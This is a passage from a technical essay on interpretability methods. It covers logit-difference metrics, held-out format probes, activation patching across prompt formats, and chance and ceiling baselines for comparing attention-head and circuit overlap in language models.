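The effects are almost identical on this scale, although one changes the probability by 25 percentage points and the other by 2. Heads that work against the right answer can also be hard to detect when effects are measured in probability, because if corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

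A better measure is the difference between two logits. In the open-ended format, the researcher subtracts the logit of "round" from that of "flat". In the lettered format, they subtract the logit of the letter for "round" from that of the letter for "flat". Both differences compare the same two meanings. In every format, a difference of zero indicates no preference, and guessing between the two answers is right half the time. The measure leaves out other good antonyms and does not detect heads that make all the letters more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Reporting accuracy as well would show whether a change in the logits is large enough to alter the answer.

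Logits for words and letters may still vary over different ranges. One solution is to divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts in the same format, but this ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found this problem with a similar measure of circuit quality in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. Extreme errors usually came from prompts with a gap near zero.

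Dividing the total recovery by the total gap, instead of averaging each prompt's ratio, avoids most of the distortion from prompts with small gaps. Suppose that two prompts have gaps of 4 and 0.1, and that patching recovers 2 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The average of the two ratios is 1.75, which seems to show that patching recovers more than the whole gap. The ratio of the totals is 2.3/4.1, or 0.56.

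### Why pooled success is not enough

Even a fully balanced study can make two separate representations look like one. Suppose that a model represents the concept along one coordinate in open-ended prompts and along another in multiple choice. A researcher who pools the formats gets a mean of (½, ½) for antonyms and (−½, −½) for synonyms. The difference of means is

$$w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12) - (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12) = (1, 1)$$

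A researcher who uses only the open-ended prompts gets (2, 0) instead.

| Prompt | Activation | Score with the pooled probe | Score with the open-ended probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | (1, 0) | +1 | +2 |
| Synonym, open-ended | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| Synonym, multiple choice | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The pooled probe classifies every prompt correctly, and it would still do so with new words and wordings in the same two formats. The open-ended probe does no better than chance on multiple-choice prompts, because it gives antonyms and synonyms the same score. In this example, the formats share no representation of the concept, and the pooled probe works by adding up a separate representation for each format.

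Circuits can have the same problem. When Rai and colleagues traced one circuit on a mixture of two tasks, 88% to 99% of its connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks, depending on the tasks, model and method. They suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before tracing any circuits. In the seven cases where two variants' circuits each failed on the other variant, this grouping mostly separated the variants. In the other cases, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so finding no separation between formats would prove little.

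The researcher therefore has to hold out a whole format, choosing the heads or training the probe without any multiple-choice prompts and then testing only on multiple-choice prompts. They should compare the result with chance and with a probe trained on the same number of multiple-choice prompts. If that second probe also fails, the concept may not be linearly readable in multiple choice. The test should compare how the probe ranks antonyms and synonyms, since a constant difference in scores between formats doesn't affect the ranking.

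A held-out test can miss a weak shared signal, and training on more formats makes it easier to find. Add to the example a coordinate with a value of +0.5 for antonyms and −0.5 for synonyms in every format, and let each format also have a coordinate of its own with values of +1 and −1. A probe trained on one format points along (1, 0.5), where the second number is the weight on the shared coordinate. In a new format, an antonym's distance from the boundary is

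$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.22$$

With four training formats, each format's own coordinate gets a weight of only ¼, and the distance becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{4 \times (\tfrac14)^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.35$$

If the noise is equal in all directions, the signal in the new format is about 58% stronger. The training formats must still differ from the held-out one in the feature under study. For example, training on English, French and Spanish open-ended prompts and testing on German ones would not measure the effect of answer options, because none of the prompts include them.

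### Moving the relation from one format to another

A successful held-out probe shows that the relation is readable in the same way in both formats. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can copy the heads' outputs from an open-ended prompt with synonym examples into a multiple-choice prompt with antonym examples. Suppose the model answers the open-ended query "angry" with "furious". The multiple-choice query is "spherical", with "flat" as option b and "round" as option c, and without patching the model answers b. If the heads carry the relation in a form the model can use in both formats, patching should change the answer to c, which neither prompt would produce alone. Tao and colleagues used the same logic to separate inferring an answer from putting it into words.

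The copied outputs also contain information about the open-ended format, which could disrupt the multiple-choice prompt. To avoid this, the researcher can copy only the deviation from the format's average:

$$a' = \bar a_{\mathrm{MC}} + (a_{\mathrm{OE}} - \bar a_{\mathrm{OE}})$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{OE}}$ is a head's output on the open-ended prompt, and the two averages cover both concepts in each format. In the two-coordinate example, this patch would still fail because it would change the open-ended coordinate and leave the multiple-choice one at zero, so the model would favor neither b nor c.

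The patch could also fail because it comes too late, after the model has compared the options with the query. To check this, the researcher can patch between two multiple-choice prompts with different queries. If that switches the answer but patching from the open-ended prompt doesn't, timing is a poor explanation. If neither patch switches the answer, the researcher can try earlier positions, such as the ends of the worked examples, or patch more heads at once.

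### Chance and ceiling for shared heads

Researchers often rank heads separately in two formats and count how many appear in both lists. With N heads and two random lists of length K, the expected number of shared heads is K²/N. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing at least x heads:

$$P(\text{at least } x) = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{K}} \sum_{s=0}^{x-1} \binom{K}{s}\binom{N-K}{K-s}$$

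Two random lists of 20 heads, drawn from the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, would share an average of 400/1,024, or about 0.39. Davidson and colleagues found four shared heads between the top-20 lists for instructions and examples. Random lists would share four or more only about once in 2,400 comparisons.

This calculation assumes that every head in the model is equally likely to appear on the list. If important heads occur only in certain layers, even unrelated lists will overlap more often. The table shows the overlap expected if both lists could include only heads from the same group of layers.

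| Layers available | Heads available | Expected shared heads | Chance of sharing four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 1,024 | 0.39 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 512 | 0.78 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 1.56 | 6% |

A fairer chance level comes from shuffling the heads within each layer many times and counting the overlap each time.

The overlap also has a ceiling, since two rankings made in the same format won't agree perfectly. To estimate the ceiling, the researcher splits the queries for one format into random halves, ranks the heads on each half and compares the two lists. Suppose the halves share 13 of their top 20 heads, while two formats share four. As a fraction of the distance from chance to the ceiling, the agreement between formats is

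$$\frac{4 - 0.39}{13 - 0.39} = 0.29$$

If the halves shared only five heads, the same calculation would give 0.78, and the four heads shared between formats would be evidence of similarity. The comparison between formats should also use half the queries, because rankings from more data are usually more stable.

In Davidson and colleagues' study, the top attention heads for instructions barely changed between short and long instructions or between three types of uninformative text. This suggests that the sets of top heads can overlap heavily when both come from instructions, which makes the small overlap between the top heads for instructions and those for examples more meaningful.

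Splitting the prompts by wording gives a second, stricter ceiling on the overlap to expect between formats. If two open-ended wordings share only five of their top heads, an overlap of four between formats is not evidence that adding options changes more than rewording does. Because heads near the cut-off can easily move in or out of the top set, the researcher should also compare the heads' scores directly.

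### How much circuits vary within a format

Studies of circuits usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 heads each that share four heads have an index of 4/36, or about 0.11.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for three tasks 100 times and traced a new circuit each time, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The average index was only 0.561, although the format was the same. They tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Changing the tracing method's settings sometimes lowered the overlap to below 0.1.

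Some of this instability may come from poor circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, so replacing one or two could change the index a lot. On two of the three tasks, the circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of inputs. Larger, more accurate circuits might be more stable.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and traced a circuit on each set. The circuits overlapped at least as much under their improved scoring method as under the standard one, so part of the variation comes from how researchers score connections. The improved method did not remove the effect of wording. When they traced circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Overlap was substantial within each group and almost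 zero between them.

Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with this result. But they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, and they used different paraphrases. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the task in endless ways. In a study of antonyms, a difference between formats therefore counts only if it is larger than the differences between wordings within the same format.

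High overlap can be misleading too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one common method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as removing its own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were feed-forward blocks.

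An overlap index of 0.56 between the open-ended and multiple-choice antonym circuits could reflect parts that the model needs for almost any task. The researcher should count attention heads separately from feed-forward blocks, and compare this overlap with the overlap between antonyms in one format and plurals in the other. If the antonym heads are specific to antonyms, removing them should also reduce performance on antonyms more than on plurals. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. Matching the layers as well would make this control stricter.

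Low overlap between the circuits found for two formats doesn't prove that the formats use different mechanisms, because a model can have two largely separate circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the same task with as few shared connections as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, but only 4.1% of all the connections in the two circuits combined. Each circuit was 100% accurate alone, and removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

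Removing each format's heads separately and testing the model on both formats would provide better evidence than measuring how much the two sets of heads overlap. If the formats depend on different heads, removing either set should mainly harm answers in its own format. If only one set has this effect, the result is harder to interpret, because one format may be more fragile than the other.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
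|---|---|---|
| The heads help produce antonyms in one format | On new words in that format, patching them changes the answer more than patching random heads from the same layers | The effect disappears on new words, or random heads have a similar effect |
| The heads help in every format | Heads chosen without a format also affect answers in that format | They have no effect in the held-out format, although other heads do |
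| Antonymy is readable in the same way in every format | A probe trained without a format works there about as well as one trained on it | The held-out probe is at chance, but a probe trained on that format works |
| The model uses a shared signal for the relation | Copying the synonym signal from an open-ended prompt switches a multiple-choice answer from the antonym to the synonym | Copying works within each format but not between them |
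| The formats depend on different heads | Overlap is lower between formats than between wordings, and removing each format's heads mainly harms that format | Removing either set of heads harms both formats about equally |
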